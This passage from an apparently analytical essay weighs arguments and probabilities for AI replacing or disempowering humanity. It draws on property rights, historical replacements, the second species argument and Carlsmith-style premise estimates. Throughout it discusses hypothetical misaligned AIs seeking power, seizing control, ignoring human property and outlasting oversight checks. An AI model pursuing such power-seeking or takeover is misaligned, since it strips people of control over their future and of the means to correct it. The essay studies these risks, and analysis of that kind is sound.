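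They think a small human share would be unsafe too, because p could be close to zero. AIs could respect one another's property and ignore ours, just as a farmer can take his hens' eggs without getting a reputation as a thief. The AIs might inspect one another's minds to check for honesty, or jointly build a new AI that they all trusted. People could not take part, because they could not tell an honest design from a fraudulent one.

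Assadi replies that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and that one party could hide a flaw in a jointly built system. He accepts that his argument fails if a single AI dominates, if AIs become so good at coordinating that they no longer need property rights, or if they settle on a rule that only AIs can own things. He expects none of these because he thinks AIs will join the economy gradually, in firms that also employ people, so the world could divide into sides in many ways other than AIs against humans. He puts the chance of an explosion in AI ability, driven by AIs improving their own software, at only 5 to 10%.

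Someone also has to enforce the law. Assadi observes that a man selling ice cream on a beach is safe from Amazon, although Amazon is far more sophisticated. But the man can call the police, and the police and judges are people who regard him as having rights. If AI systems made up the police, the courts and the army, a human's title to land would protect them only as far as those systems were willing to enforce it. Fear of setting a precedent might make them willing for a while. People would be much better protected if they still controlled some of the enforcers, or if the enforcers cared about them for other reasons.

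### Usefulness and substitutes

A weaker party without rights may still be safe if it is useful. For example, farmers pay beekeepers to bring hives to their orchards because many crops need bees to pollinate them.

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, applies this idea to an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and is too strong for anyone to punish. It can take everything people produce, which earns it S now but only s in each later period, because people then have little reason to produce more. Or it can tax them and earn T in every period. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, measure its patience, meaning how much it values a payment next period compared with the same payment now. Taxing is at least as good if

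δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

For example, if seizing everything earns 100 now and 10 in each later period, while taxing earns 40 in every period, the AI will tax as long as δ is at least two thirds. Thompson expects an AI with no natural lifespan to be patient enough. In his model, the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the AI, they cannot move to a rival AI's territory, and the AI cares little about the future.

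All of this depends on the AI continuing to have a use for what people make. Thompson expects it to, because even a superintelligence might prefer to save its computing power for harder problems. But in the land example, an AI that removed the people would earn 100 in every later period too. Then s equals S, the left side of the inequality is zero, and no amount of patience makes taxing worthwhile. A patient AI would have more reason to spend time and money on replacing people, since it would value the later gains more.

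The same could happen to the bees. If a cheap machine pollinated almond trees just as well, growers would stop paying for hives. Something like this happened to American horses. There were about 26 million around 1920, counting mules, but cars and tractors replaced them, and by 1960 only about 3 million were left. There are now between 6 and 7 million, mostly because people enjoy having them. Soares uses horses to argue that once an animal stops being useful, its survival depends on whether someone likes it.

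People who expect AI to have no use for us often say that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, thinks this is because we can't tell ants what we want or what we would give them in return, even though they could do useful work. She estimates that a million ants could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 worth of food a day, much less than a human cleaner costs. AI systems can talk to people. Even a person with no useful skills could agree to move out of the way, and that might take fewer resources than killing them.

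Grace also accepts that people would eventually be less useful to AI than ants could be to us. So usefulness seems likely to protect people during a transition, but much less likely to protect them forever. The transition could still matter a great deal, because people could use it to build AI systems that care about them or to keep control of some of the enforcers.

### Survival without control

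*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that present trends will likely lead to a future in which people survive and live well but AIs hold almost all the power and resources. Farm animals suffer because people extract something valuable from them, but advanced AIs would want nothing from people and so would have no such reason to mistreat them. If AIs cared about people even slightly, they could keep them healthy and free within a small allotment, using technology that would take almost none of the AIs' resources.

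According to the essay, this would still be a severe loss. About 4 billion galaxies are within reach, and at a hundred billion stars each, they contain roughly 4 × 10²⁰ stars. People might get one of those stars. That would limit how many people could ever live, how long their civilization could last, and how far any of them could develop if they wanted to become more than human.

A commenter called this outcome a fragile balance, because people would die out if AIs valued them slightly less than other uses of the same resources, and would have some real power if AIs valued them slightly more. The range between those outcomes is probably wider than this suggests, since people have kept giant pandas alive for decades without giving them any power. But pandas depend on people continuing to care about them, and a humanity that could not defend itself would depend on AIs in the same way for as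 long as it existed.

In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and Assadi would call it an existential catastrophe if a misaligned AI created a nearly worthless future but conserved *Homo sapiens* as we conserve pandas. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that survival would usually not be enough. On their book's website, they compare such survival to drinking poison and being saved by a miracle cure that leaves you paralysed from the neck down.

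How bad comfortable dependence is depends partly on how value grows with resources. If twice as many good lives are always twice as valuable, a humanity confined to one star has lost nearly all the value it could have had. But MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" in which 100 billion people live happy and free lives, mostly without conflict, and nature flourishes. By ordinary moral standards, this would achieve a large part of what any future could, and one star provides more than enough energy for it.

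Such a life might still lack secure freedom, which resources cannot supply. The people in this utopia decide together how they live. If an AI had granted them that freedom and could withdraw it, some would say that humanity had lost its potential, even if nobody ever noticed a restriction. This situation would not be a catastrophe on Cappelen and colleagues' narrower definition.

### If AI systems are worthy successors

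How much is lost also depends on what the AIs do with the rest of the universe. They might fill it with factories that nobody experiences or enjoys. Or they might be conscious, with friendships, curiosity and art, and live lives at least as good as ours. Greaves suggests that in the second case, a person who cares equally about all minds might think little of value had been lost.

Even Yudkowsky and Soares do not oppose successors in principle. Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine*, a review that favours building superintelligence, cites a footnote in their book saying that life from Earth, including superhuman minds, "should eventually go forth and fill the stars with fun and wonder". They object to doing this in such a hurry that it kills everyone. Intelligence alone would not make an AI a worthy successor, since a system could be brilliant at engineering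 and have no experiences. Nobody yet has a reliable test for whether a system has experiences.

Killing eight billion people would be unacceptable even if a good successor replaced them. Someone can believe that the successor would use the universe well and still think the killing a terrible crime.

### Futures between the best and the worst

These cases are hard to sort into catastrophes and successes, and MacAskill and Assadi argue that sorting them this way can mislead. They criticize Bostrom's rule of thumb that people who want to help the world as a whole should maximize the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. The rule makes sense if nearly every possible future is either close to worthless or close to some very high value, an assumption they call Dichotomy and reject.

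One defence of Dichotomy is that any decent civilization would gradually develop into a nearly ideal society. They answer that an immortal dictator, for example, might learn what is good and not care. Another is that value has an upper limit low enough for most surviving civilizations to reach. They reply that suffering has no such limit, so some bad futures could still be far worse than others. The last is that the best use of resources is so much better than any other that only a future devoted to it has significant value. They are undecided about that claim, but think Dichotomy would still fail if it were true, because different groups could divide up space, with a third of it, say, going to the best use and the rest to something nearly worthless.

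They illustrate the practical difference with a choice about world government. Forming one would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero but make every later period 5% less valuable, because it would be more authoritarian and less diverse. If a future without it is worth 100, refusing has an expected value of 99 and accepting has one of 95. A person who considered only existential risk would accept, despite the lower expected value.

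The same reasoning applies to a future shared with AIs. If value is proportional to resources, a future in which humanity keeps 10% of them is ten times as valuable as one in which it keeps 1%, although many people would call both catastrophes. People would then have reason to negotiate for a larger share even if they could not win control. MacAskill and Assadi think decisions made this century could fix these shares permanently, because AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely and settled star systems may be very hard to conquer.

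The definition chosen can therefore change the answer more than any new evidence about AI. The table below takes Greenblatt's case, in which misaligned AI has seized effectively all power, and uses his estimate for extinction.

| What counts as the catastrophe | Chance, given the takeover |
|---|---|
| Every human dies | About 25% |
| People permanently lose control of their future | Close to 100% |
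| The future loses most of its value, if value grows with resources and the AIs' lives are worth nothing | Close to 100% |
| The future loses most of its value, if good lives for people around one star would be enough | 25%, plus the chance that the survivors live badly |
| The future loses most of its value, if the AIs' lives can matter as much as ours | The chance that the AIs have no experiences worth having |

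The last figure could be higher or lower than the first, since it depends on what the AIs are like rather than on whether people survive. The definitions matter most to people who expect AIs to spare us, because they still have to decide whether survival is enough. The definitions matter much less to Yudkowsky and Soares, who think a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone and would put nearly every row close to 100%.

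## Compare earlier cases in which one dominant process replaced another

New processes have become dominant on Earth before, so the argument can be checked against history. Its conclusion is more believable if those changes usually destroyed whatever had thrived under the old process. Yudkowsky and Hanson spent much of their 2008 debate on how to interpret this history. They accepted roughly the same dates but disagreed about which changes mattered, so they expected different things from AI.

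### Two accounts of the past

Yudkowsky divides history by what was doing the optimizing. In *The First World Takeover*, he writes that nothing did any optimizing for about nine billion years after the Big Bang. A star that burned for a long time did not pass on its structure to other stars, so anything complicated had to arise by luck. Finding an object with 40 bits of optimization would have meant looking through about a trillion objects. This ended when a molecule appeared that copied itself. Its mistakes mattered more than the copying itself, because a few of them produced better copiers, whose own mistakes produced still better ones. This was the start of natural selection.

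Human minds came next. Natural selection takes millions of years to produce a complex new design, while a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes what a process produces from how the process works. Natural selection produced cats and butterflies, which didn't change how it works. Sex did, by mixing genes from two parents. Writing and science improved human thinking in a similar way, but nobody has yet redesigned the brain. Yudkowsky thinks changes to how a process works are rare and that each one sped up what followed. An AI that could rewrite itself might make them continually.

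In *The Weak Inside View*, Yudkowsky (2008) predicts that progress would speed up if engineers thought a million times faster, but he gives no growth rate. Elsewhere in the debate, he illustrates growth with a wheelbarrow. Pushed at a constant speed, it covers equal distances in equal times. If its speed is proportional to the distance x it has already covered, then dx/dt = kx and the distance grows exponentially. He expects a self-improving AI to stall if it starts below some threshold of ability and to improve explosively if it starts above it.

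In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum, Hanson divides history into long periods of steady growth separated by sudden jumps to a faster rate.

| Growth mode | Began | Doubling time | Speed relative to the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains (size) | About 550 million years ago | 34 million years | |
| Foraging (population) | About 2 million years ago | 230,000 years | 150 times |
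| Farming (population and output) | About 10,000 years ago | 900 years | 250 times |
| Industry (output) | About 300 years ago | 15 years | 60 times |

The foraging figure comes from an increase from 10,000 early humans to about 4 million over 2 million years. That is log₂ 400, or about 8.6 doublings. If the next jump is between 60-fold and 250-fold, the world economy will double every three weeks to three months. (Hanson's article gives a week to a month, but dividing 15 years by his own factors gives the longer times.)

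*The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* explains what might cause the jump. Factories can double their machinery within months, but extra machines are of little use without extra workers, who take decades to raise and train. If machines could do the workers' jobs, output would be Y = AK, where K is the stock of machines and A is the yearly output per unit of K. Reinvesting a share s of output would double the stock every ln 2 / (sA) years. If machines produced six times their own value each year and half of that output went into new machines, the stock would double about every 12 weeks.

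Hanson doesn't expect one AI to take over. *Outside View of Singularity* argues that each new growth mode has given its first adopters a smaller advantage over others, because information now spreads more easily and economies depend more on one another. Britain started the industrial revolution but gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe as a whole gained a lot relative to everyone else. Hanson put the chance of a single hand-coded AI suddenly going from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful below 1%, and believed Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

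Hanson also tested the rival theory that changes in how people think cause the great speedups. If that were right, writing would explain farming, and science would explain industry. But few early farmers could write, and what they wrote didn't help much with crops. Yudkowsky replied that he was not trying to predict growth. He gave the example of a new kind of wolf that hunts 20% better but uses 10% more energy. The wolf population could fall even though selection had improved the wolf. He thought farming mattered because it fed many more brains and left a surplus for specialists. Hanson asked a good question, which the wolf example doesn't address: if such changes did not cause the past speedups, why should anyone worry that one would cause a speedup in future?

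Hanson's own curve is also rather uncertain. Hanson (1998), in *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, concludes only that the past "weakly suggests" a new mode, and in the debate he put the chance of the pattern breaking at between a quarter and a half. *Hyperbolic growth* lists successive doubling times for world output from AD 0: 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years. These look more like gradual acceleration than a jump between two steady rates. The most recent doublings have taken 20 years or more. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* thought the data were so bad that sophisticated mathematics might add nothing to an ordinary verbal argument.

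Hanson expected copies of scanned human brains to come first, and Yudkowsky thought AI written by hand more likely than Hanson did. Developers instead train the leading systems of 2026 on data. Several companies have systems of similar ability, which fits Hanson's picture better, but no system has yet improved itself without people, so the main test of Yudkowsky's prediction is still to come. Their disagreement matters less to the argument about replacement than it seems, because Hanson also expects machines to do most of the work and earn most of the income. The two disagree about how suddenly the change would happen and how many parties would share the power.

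### Who lost and who gained

The oldest commonly cited example is the rise of oxygen. Some microbes were releasing it by about 2.9 billion years ago, according to *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, but it stayed scarce until about 2.45 billion years ago, when it rose to roughly 1% of the air. Oxygen poisons many microbes that evolved without it. *The strange history of atmospheric oxygen* calls the resulting extinction one of the most disastrous in Earth's history.

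That claim is much more confident than the evidence allows. Algeo and Shen (2023), in *Theory and classification of mass extinction causation*, consider mass deaths a reasonable inference but find little evidence of a mass extinction. *Microbial Diversity and Sulfur Cycling in an Early Earth Analogue* offers some indirect support, since it found far more kinds of microbe in oxygen-free conditions at a modern site than in the water exposed to air. But microbes that cannot tolerate oxygen still had places to live. The deep ocean did not fill with oxygen until about 580 million years ago, as *Anaerobic animals from an ancient, anoxic ecological niche* explains, and such microbes still live in mud and in human intestines. The evidence is better for a later die-off, when oxygen fell again. Stanford's *Ancient die-off greater than the dinosaur extinction* describes it as probably larger than the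 one that killed the dinosaurs.

Land plants may be a better example of harm by side effect. Algeo and Shen link their spread to two of the five largest extinctions of the past 540 million years. Roots broke up rock, and rivers carried the nutrients to the sea, where they fed huge blooms of algae and the water lost its oxygen. Most of the victims lived in tropical seas and had never competed with land plants. The process took millions of years, and its timing remains uncertain because the fossil record of early plants is poor. In both cases natural selection stayed dominant and only the organisms that did well under it changed, so neither was a full replacement.

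The spread of humans was one such replacement. People had reached Australia by about 50,000 years ago and spread through the Americas by about 14,000 years ago. Australia lost about 88% of its genera (groups of related species) of mammals heavier than about 44 kilograms, South America 83%, North America 72%, Eurasia 36% and Africa 18%. A changing climate contributed, particularly in the north, but it doesn't easily explain why Africa, where large animals had lived alongside humans the longest, lost the smallest share. The losses took thousands of years. The Neanderthals also disappeared, about 40,000 years ago, though most people outside Africa still carry a little of their DNA.

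Wild land mammals now together weigh about 20 million tonnes and wild sea mammals about 40 million. People weigh about 390 million tonnes and their livestock about 630 million. Wild mammals therefore make up less than 6% of the total. Apart from people, the mammals that gained most were the ones that people kept for meat, milk or work.

When culture overtook genes as the main source of change in human life, no species lost out directly. Natural selection lost influence, but humans still reproduced successfully for a long time, and their population grew from about 4 million to 8 billion. That growth may be ending, since people in more than half of all countries now have too few children to keep the population steady without immigration. Selection still operates, but often in conditions that culture created. For example, after some peoples began keeping dairy animals about 9,000 years ago,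 a mutation that lets adults digest milk spread among them over thousands of years.

Industry overtook farming within a few centuries, and humanity as a whole gained enormously. World life expectancy has risen from about 30 years in 1800 to more than 70. Some workers lost out. When cars arrived, pay fell for saddle makers and stable hands but rose for machinists and designers. IEEE Spectrum attributes such gains to the tasks that machines could not do, which became more valuable as machines did the rest. Hanson warns that wages could fall too low to live on if machines could do everything. The most reassuring precedent therefore depends on some tasks remaining beyond machines, and advanced AI might leave none.

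### When the losers were people

*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay written with extensive help from AI, collects many examples of colonial conquest, in which one group of people overpowered another. Francisco Pizarro took control of the Inca Empire with a few hundred Spaniards by capturing its emperor during a civil war, after disease had weakened the population. Between 1492 and 1600, the population of the Americas fell by perhaps 90%, mostly because of diseases from Europe. The Spanish had a reason to keep people alive because they wanted workers, but the population still collapsed.

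Settlers in Australia mainly wanted land. The Aboriginal population fell from at least several hundred thousand in 1788 to about 100,000 around 1900. Nearly a million Australians are now Indigenous, but they have not regained control of the continent. Some conquered peoples disappeared, though most survived in some form. The historical record is therefore stronger evidence that a weaker group can permanently lose control than that it will die out.

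The essay's examples all support the same conclusion because its author was looking for such precedents. A commenter on *A primer on risks from AI* noted that technologically weaker groups have sometimes resisted successfully. Ethiopia, for instance, defeated an invading Italian army in 1896. Disease and local allies also contributed heavily to the conquests in the Americas, so those cases do not isolate the effect of superior technology or planning.

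### The second species argument

AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* condenses the whole case for concern into three premises, using humans' rise at the expense of other animals as the precedent.

1. Humans dominate other species mainly because of their superior cognitive abilities.
2. If another "species" appears with better cognitive abilities than humans, humans will lose control of the future, and the future will lose most of its value.
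3. AI will become that species.

Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem, because what happens to gorillas now depends on what humans decide. Joe Carlsmith sometimes uses the argument when he has only two sentences to explain the risk, but he admits that its logic is far from airtight.

The first premise has obvious exceptions. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths but do not dominate them, and calculators do sums better than any person without dominating people. Intelligence might bring dominance only above some threshold. In a dialogue by Yudkowsky, set before civilization, a sceptic asks why chimpanzees would not join the human trade in ideas, since they share 95% of their genes with humans and so should be 95% as good at it. The answer is that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee would take more effort than its contribution would be worth. A small difference in brains can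 matter a great deal if it determines who can build on other people's ideas.

That answer also supports the more serious objection, that humans dominate through culture, as Grace's example of a Stone Age genius illustrates. An AI that was only cleverer than any individual might therefore not dominate anyone. But AI systems learn from human writing, and a company can copy what one system has learned to a million others. If human power comes from accumulated knowledge, AI will have that knowledge too. The objection is stronger against the idea of a single machine outwitting the world than against gradual replacement.

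Insects are a problem for the second premise. Ants alone outweigh all wild birds and mammals combined, even though people are more intelligent and have insecticides. But insects are small and breed quickly, and many live on what people grow or throw away. The animals that died out after humans arrived were mostly large and slow to breed, as people are. On the other hand, people are far more numerous than mammoths ever were, and they can plan. Insects show that a species can survive without being dominant, but they have no more control over the future than gorillas do.

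Relations between states are more encouraging, since stronger states seldom exterminate weaker ones. IEEE Spectrum similarly argues that within a society, nobody fears right-handed people will exterminate the left-handed, because the two groups work together and marry one another. Hanson concludes that robots well integrated into the economy would be unlikely to exterminate people. But states are made up of people with the same bodily needs, and the citizens of the stronger state often object to a massacre. Where conquerors saw the inhabitants mainly as an obstacle, as in parts of Australia, the record is much worse. The comparison is reassuring only if AI systems would have similar reasons for restraint.

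### Large changes and large risks

*Argument for AI x-risk from large impacts* (AI Impacts, 2021) makes a weaker argument that doesn't rely on an analogy with animals. It says that advanced AI will probably affect the world more than other developments, and that developments with larger effects are usually more worth influencing. This supports only the conclusion that AI deserves attention. To conclude that AI is dangerous, one must also assume that large changes bring large risks.

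A simple model shows how a technology with larger effects can be more likely to cause a catastrophe even if its typical result is better. Suppose a technology's effect on human welfare follows a bell curve with an average of +1 and a standard deviation of 1, and any result below −3 is a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is then about 1 in 30,000. If the effects are three times as large, the average is +3 and the standard deviation is 3, so the chance rises to about 1 in 44. Electricity is consistent with this model. It changed almost everything people do, mostly for the better, and one good result is to be expected when 43 in 44 such technologies avoid catastrophe.

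"Large" could mean almost anything. AI Impacts asks whether modern science counts as one development, and whether another year of successful farming or a single improvement to an algorithm does too. Grouping more things together makes the development larger without making it more dangerous. It is also unclear whether the comparison is with a world that never builds AI or one that never changes at all. Flint's claim about quick gains in human power is more specific, but electricity was one of those gains too. Electricity differs from replacement because people decided what to use it for. The size of AI's effects is therefore a reason to investigate the risk, but the danger depends much more on who or what would control those effects.

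### What the comparison leaves out

There are very few earlier cases, and the estimated chance of disaster depends heavily on which ones a person counts. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a rule for small samples, the estimated chance of an outcome that occurred in k of n cases is (k + 1) / (n + 2). Someone who counts two replacements, both disastrous for those displaced, would therefore estimate a 75% chance of disaster, while someone who counts five, none disastrous, would estimate 14%.

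Yudkowsky calls the resulting dispute "reference class tennis" in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. Hanson groups AI with farming and industry. Yudkowsky would group it with the origin of life and the point when human design overtook evolution. Another participant grouped the whole idea with prophecies of a new world, which he said had never come true. Yudkowsky would rather reason about causes than choose among these. Hanson answered that causal reasoning also relies on abstractions, such as "intelligence" and "self-improving", and that people should check how well those have worked before. Both are partly right, so the historical record is weaker evidence than either side's favourite examples suggest.

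We also judge this history as descendants of the survivors. The rise of oxygen looks like progress to animals that breathe it, and Neanderthals would have described the spread of modern humans quite differently. If an earlier replacement had wiped out our ancestors, we would not be here to record it, so our line's survival through every earlier change is poor evidence that it will survive the next.

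Finally, people can choose how to train AI systems and can test them before giving them power. None of the earlier losers had this advantage, since chimpanzees did not design humans and the Incas did not design the Spanish. The closest parallel may be the East India Company, which Britain created by royal charter to trade. In 1765, after a military defeat, the Mughal emperor gave the Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal, which neither he nor his successors could take back. The British Parliament ended the Company's rule by law in 1858, after a rebellion in India. It could do this because it still controlled stronger forces than the Company did. Likewise, having designed a powerful AI system would help people only if they kept the means to overrule it.

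## Combine the premises into a probability

Several plausible premises can lead to an unlikely conclusion. If four premises each have a 70% chance of being true, given that the ones before them are, the chance that all four are true is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. Writing out this calculation helps people find which premise they disagree about, but the result is only as reliable as the probabilities assigned to the premises.

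### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known calculation of this kind concerns AI systems that seek power. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) considered systems that can plan, outperform the best humans at tasks such as research or military strategy, and understand what power over people would let them do. He estimated the chance that six statements would all be true by 2070 by estimating the chance of each one, assuming the earlier ones were true.

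Open Philanthropy, the foundation he worked for, asked others to review his draft. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* collects their comments and figures. The table includes figures from two of these reviewers, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and the philosopher David Thorstad. It also gives the combined answers of a group of superforecasters whom the company Good Judgment surveyed in 2023. Superforecasters are people with unusually good records on shorter-term questions.

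| Statement | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Kokotajlo | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 80% | 77% | 75% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% | 75% | 0.1% |
| Some seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 90% | 30% |
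| This grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 5% | 95% | 0.5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% | 98% |
| Product of the six | 5% | 0.2% | 44% | 0.00002% |
| Overall estimate they gave | 5% | 1% | 65% | 0.00002% |

Carlsmith's calculation is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05.

He gave only a 40% chance that safe systems would be much harder to build, partly because developers might remove most of the problem by selecting strongly against visible power-seeking during training. He also saw a big difference between a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and the defeat of all humanity. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He calls his numbers unstable. When he tried low and high figures for each premise, the overall estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his best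 guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

Twelve reviewers gave public estimates of the risk, ranging from about one in five million (Thorstad) to above 77% (Nate Soares). Seven were between 0.4% and 12%. Thorstad accepted that the systems would probably be possible, but he thought they would almost certainly not be hard to make safe and that a trillion-dollar accident would almost never lead to humanity's permanent defeat. The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about whether people would build such systems and find them hard to control, but much less worried about what would happen next. They also doubted that a permanent loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith considers this largely an ethical question, on which a good forecasting record matters less.

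All these figures are at least three years old, and AI has improved a great deal since. Someone who now considers the first two statements certain, and keeps Carlsmith's other figures, gets just under 10%, so faster progress alone can at most double his original estimate. A much higher estimate requires believing that the systems are harder to control, or that people would respond less well, than he assumed.

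### The five premises with numbers

In the argument about replacement, Premise 1 gets no factor of its own because the conclusion could follow without it. It still affects the other estimates, since people who think present processes suit humans only because those processes depend on humans should expect less protection once that dependence ends. Premise 2 gets two factors, one for whether replacement is possible and one for whether it happens.

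The table below gives two sets of illustrative figures, one for a person who is cautious about accepting each step and one for a person who is worried. The figures cover this century and use the wide definition of existential catastrophe. Each is conditional on everything above it in the table being true.

| Judgement | Cautious | Worried | Cautious result if only this figure changes to the worried one |
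|---|---|---|---|
| AI could displace the present processes irreversibly (premise 2) | 60% | 95% | 4.0% |
| It does so | 50% | 80% | 4.0% |
| Few reachable states are good for people (premise 3) | 70% | 95% | 3.4% |
| The new optimizers do not aim closely enough at those states (premise 4) | 30% | 75% | 6.3% |
| Nothing spares people or corrects the course (premise 5) | 40% | 80% | 5.0% |
| **All of them** | **2.5%** | **43%** | |

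Premise 4 affects the result most, because the two people differ about it by a factor of 2.5. It is also one of the hardest to settle. Experiments on current models mostly use artificial situations, and Kovarik and colleagues argued that a model realistic enough to test the danger might be too complicated to solve. Premise 3 affects the result least, since even the cautious person mostly accepts it.

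The first two rows together give the chance of replacement, which is 30% for the cautious person and 76% for the worried one. The other three give the chance of catastrophe if replacement happens, which is 8.4% for the cautious person and 57% for the worried one. Combining the cautious person's chance of replacement with the worried person's chance of catastrophe gives 17%, and the opposite combination gives 6%.

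It helps to report these two chances separately, because different evidence bears on each and different policies affect each. A new model that can do a month of research on its own makes replacement more likely, but it does not show what such systems would aim at. A ban on advanced AI reduces the chance of replacement, while better training reduces the chance that replacement goes badly.

### How the multiplication goes wrong

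The most common mistake is to estimate each premise without assuming that the earlier ones are true. Suppose there is an even chance that AI is hard to control. If it is hard, premises 4 and 5 each have a 90% chance of being true, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Averaged over both cases, each premise has a 50% chance, and multiplying these gives 25%. But the chance that both are true is (0.9² + 0.1²) / 2, or 41%, because both depend on how hard AI is to control. The same mistake can also make the estimate too high. If badly behaved AI causes frightening accidents early on, people may become more willing to stop it, so bad aims would make a successful correction more likely.

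Splitting an argument into many premises can make the final probability too low. Many people are reluctant to say 99% about anything, and if someone gives 90% to each of ten steps that are actually certain, the product is only 35%. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. To test whether it affected his estimate, Carlsmith rewrote his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits that this is a weak test because he was used to thinking about the original six premises. He also points out that shortening an argument can hide how many things have to go wrong.

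Comparing the product with a direct guess is a useful check. Kokotajlo's premises multiply to 44%, well below the 65% he gave overall. Some of the gap may come from disasters that the six premises don't cover, and such omissions are another common source of error. Carlsmith calls his 5% a lower bound for power-seeking AI because it excludes cases such as people releasing a dangerous system that didn't even look attractive to use. He would add a percentage point or two for these cases. His total also leaves out AI that helps human rulers or terrorists do terrible things.

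For the five premises, if p is the chance of catastrophe by replacement and q is the chance of an AI catastrophe by any other route when that one doesn't occur, the total is

p + (1 − p)q.

If q is 3%, the cautious total rises from 2.5% to 5.4%, and the omitted routes pose a larger danger than the one the argument describes.

A word can also change meaning partway through the argument. The worried person's 43% covers every kind of existential catastrophe, so it would be wrong to quote it as the chance of extinction. To estimate the chance of extinction, they could multiply the 76% chance of replacement by the 75% chance of bad aims, then by Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that about a quarter of takeovers by misaligned AI would kill everyone, which gives 14%. The meaning of "AI" can change too. The best evidence for premise 2 concerns many commercial systems that gradually take over work, while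 some of the strongest arguments for premise 4 concern a single system that pursues one goal without limit. Someone who supports each premise with a different kind of system may not have shown that either kind is likely to cause a catastrophe.

### Estimating the ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen and colleagues instead list four ways humanity could survive and ask how likely each one is if the previous ones have failed. They compare this to tossing up to four weighted coins, where a single head means humanity survives. The chance of destruction is therefore the product of the four chances of failure.

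One of their examples is a person who has most faith in alignment. This person gives a technical plateau a 10% chance, a worldwide ban 20%, alignment 50% and oversight 40%. The chance of destruction is

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.216, or about 22%.

At 90% for each, the chance of destruction falls to one in ten thousand, and at 10% for each, it rises to 66%. The optimist's chance of survival, 99.99%, is therefore about three times the pessimist's, 34%. Cappelen and colleagues say it is 6,561 times better, but that figure is the ratio between the pessimist's chance of destruction and the optimist's.

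Cappelen and colleagues think the risk is at least 5%, because each way of surviving faces a serious difficulty. A technical plateau would have to last for the thousands of years they consider. A ban would need rival countries to give up a technology that each of them wants. Alignment is difficult because AI systems might come into conflict with people over resources or over people's plans to control them. Cappelen and colleagues argue that every oversight check eventually relies on a person or device that can fail, and that new abilities will sometimes appear before anyone knows how to control them. Even someone who gives a technical plateau and a ban a combined 80% chance must be at least 75% sure of alignment or oversight to keep the total risk at or below 5%, since 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05.

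This method has an advantage over just criticising stories of disaster, because it makes optimists explain what they expect to save humanity. But it is just as sensitive to the number of steps. Adding another way of surviving to the list lowers the estimated danger, even if it was made by splitting an existing one in two. The ways of surviving may also depend on one another. Cappelen and colleagues note that a serious accident could persuade governments to ban dangerous research, so safety measures that prevent accidents might make a ban less likely.

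Soares objected to Carlsmith's method, arguing that survival requires many things to go right, so people should multiply the chances of success instead. If four independent safeguards each have a 50% chance of working, the chance of destruction is about 6% when any one of them is enough and about 94% when all four have to work. Alignment, which Cappelen and colleagues list as a single safeguard, might require every leading company to succeed, and to keep succeeding with each new system. Anyone estimating the risk has to decide which safeguards would be enough by themselves before choosing any numbers.

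### What researchers and forecasters expect

Many people skip the premises and estimate the conclusion directly. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. In one question, they asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

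Other questions in the survey produced somewhat different results. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a mean of 14.4% for extinction within 100 years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that 38% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, when asked to suppose that AI could outperform humans at every task. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) puts this share between 37.8% and 51.4%.

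Estimates depend at least as much on who is asked as on how the question is worded. In March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, and a discussion that included counterarguments followed. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience almost the same question as Grace, but told them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Of the 15 who knew a little about the subject beforehand, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. People who attend such a talk are hardly typical, but the result shows that newcomers' estimates can move easily.

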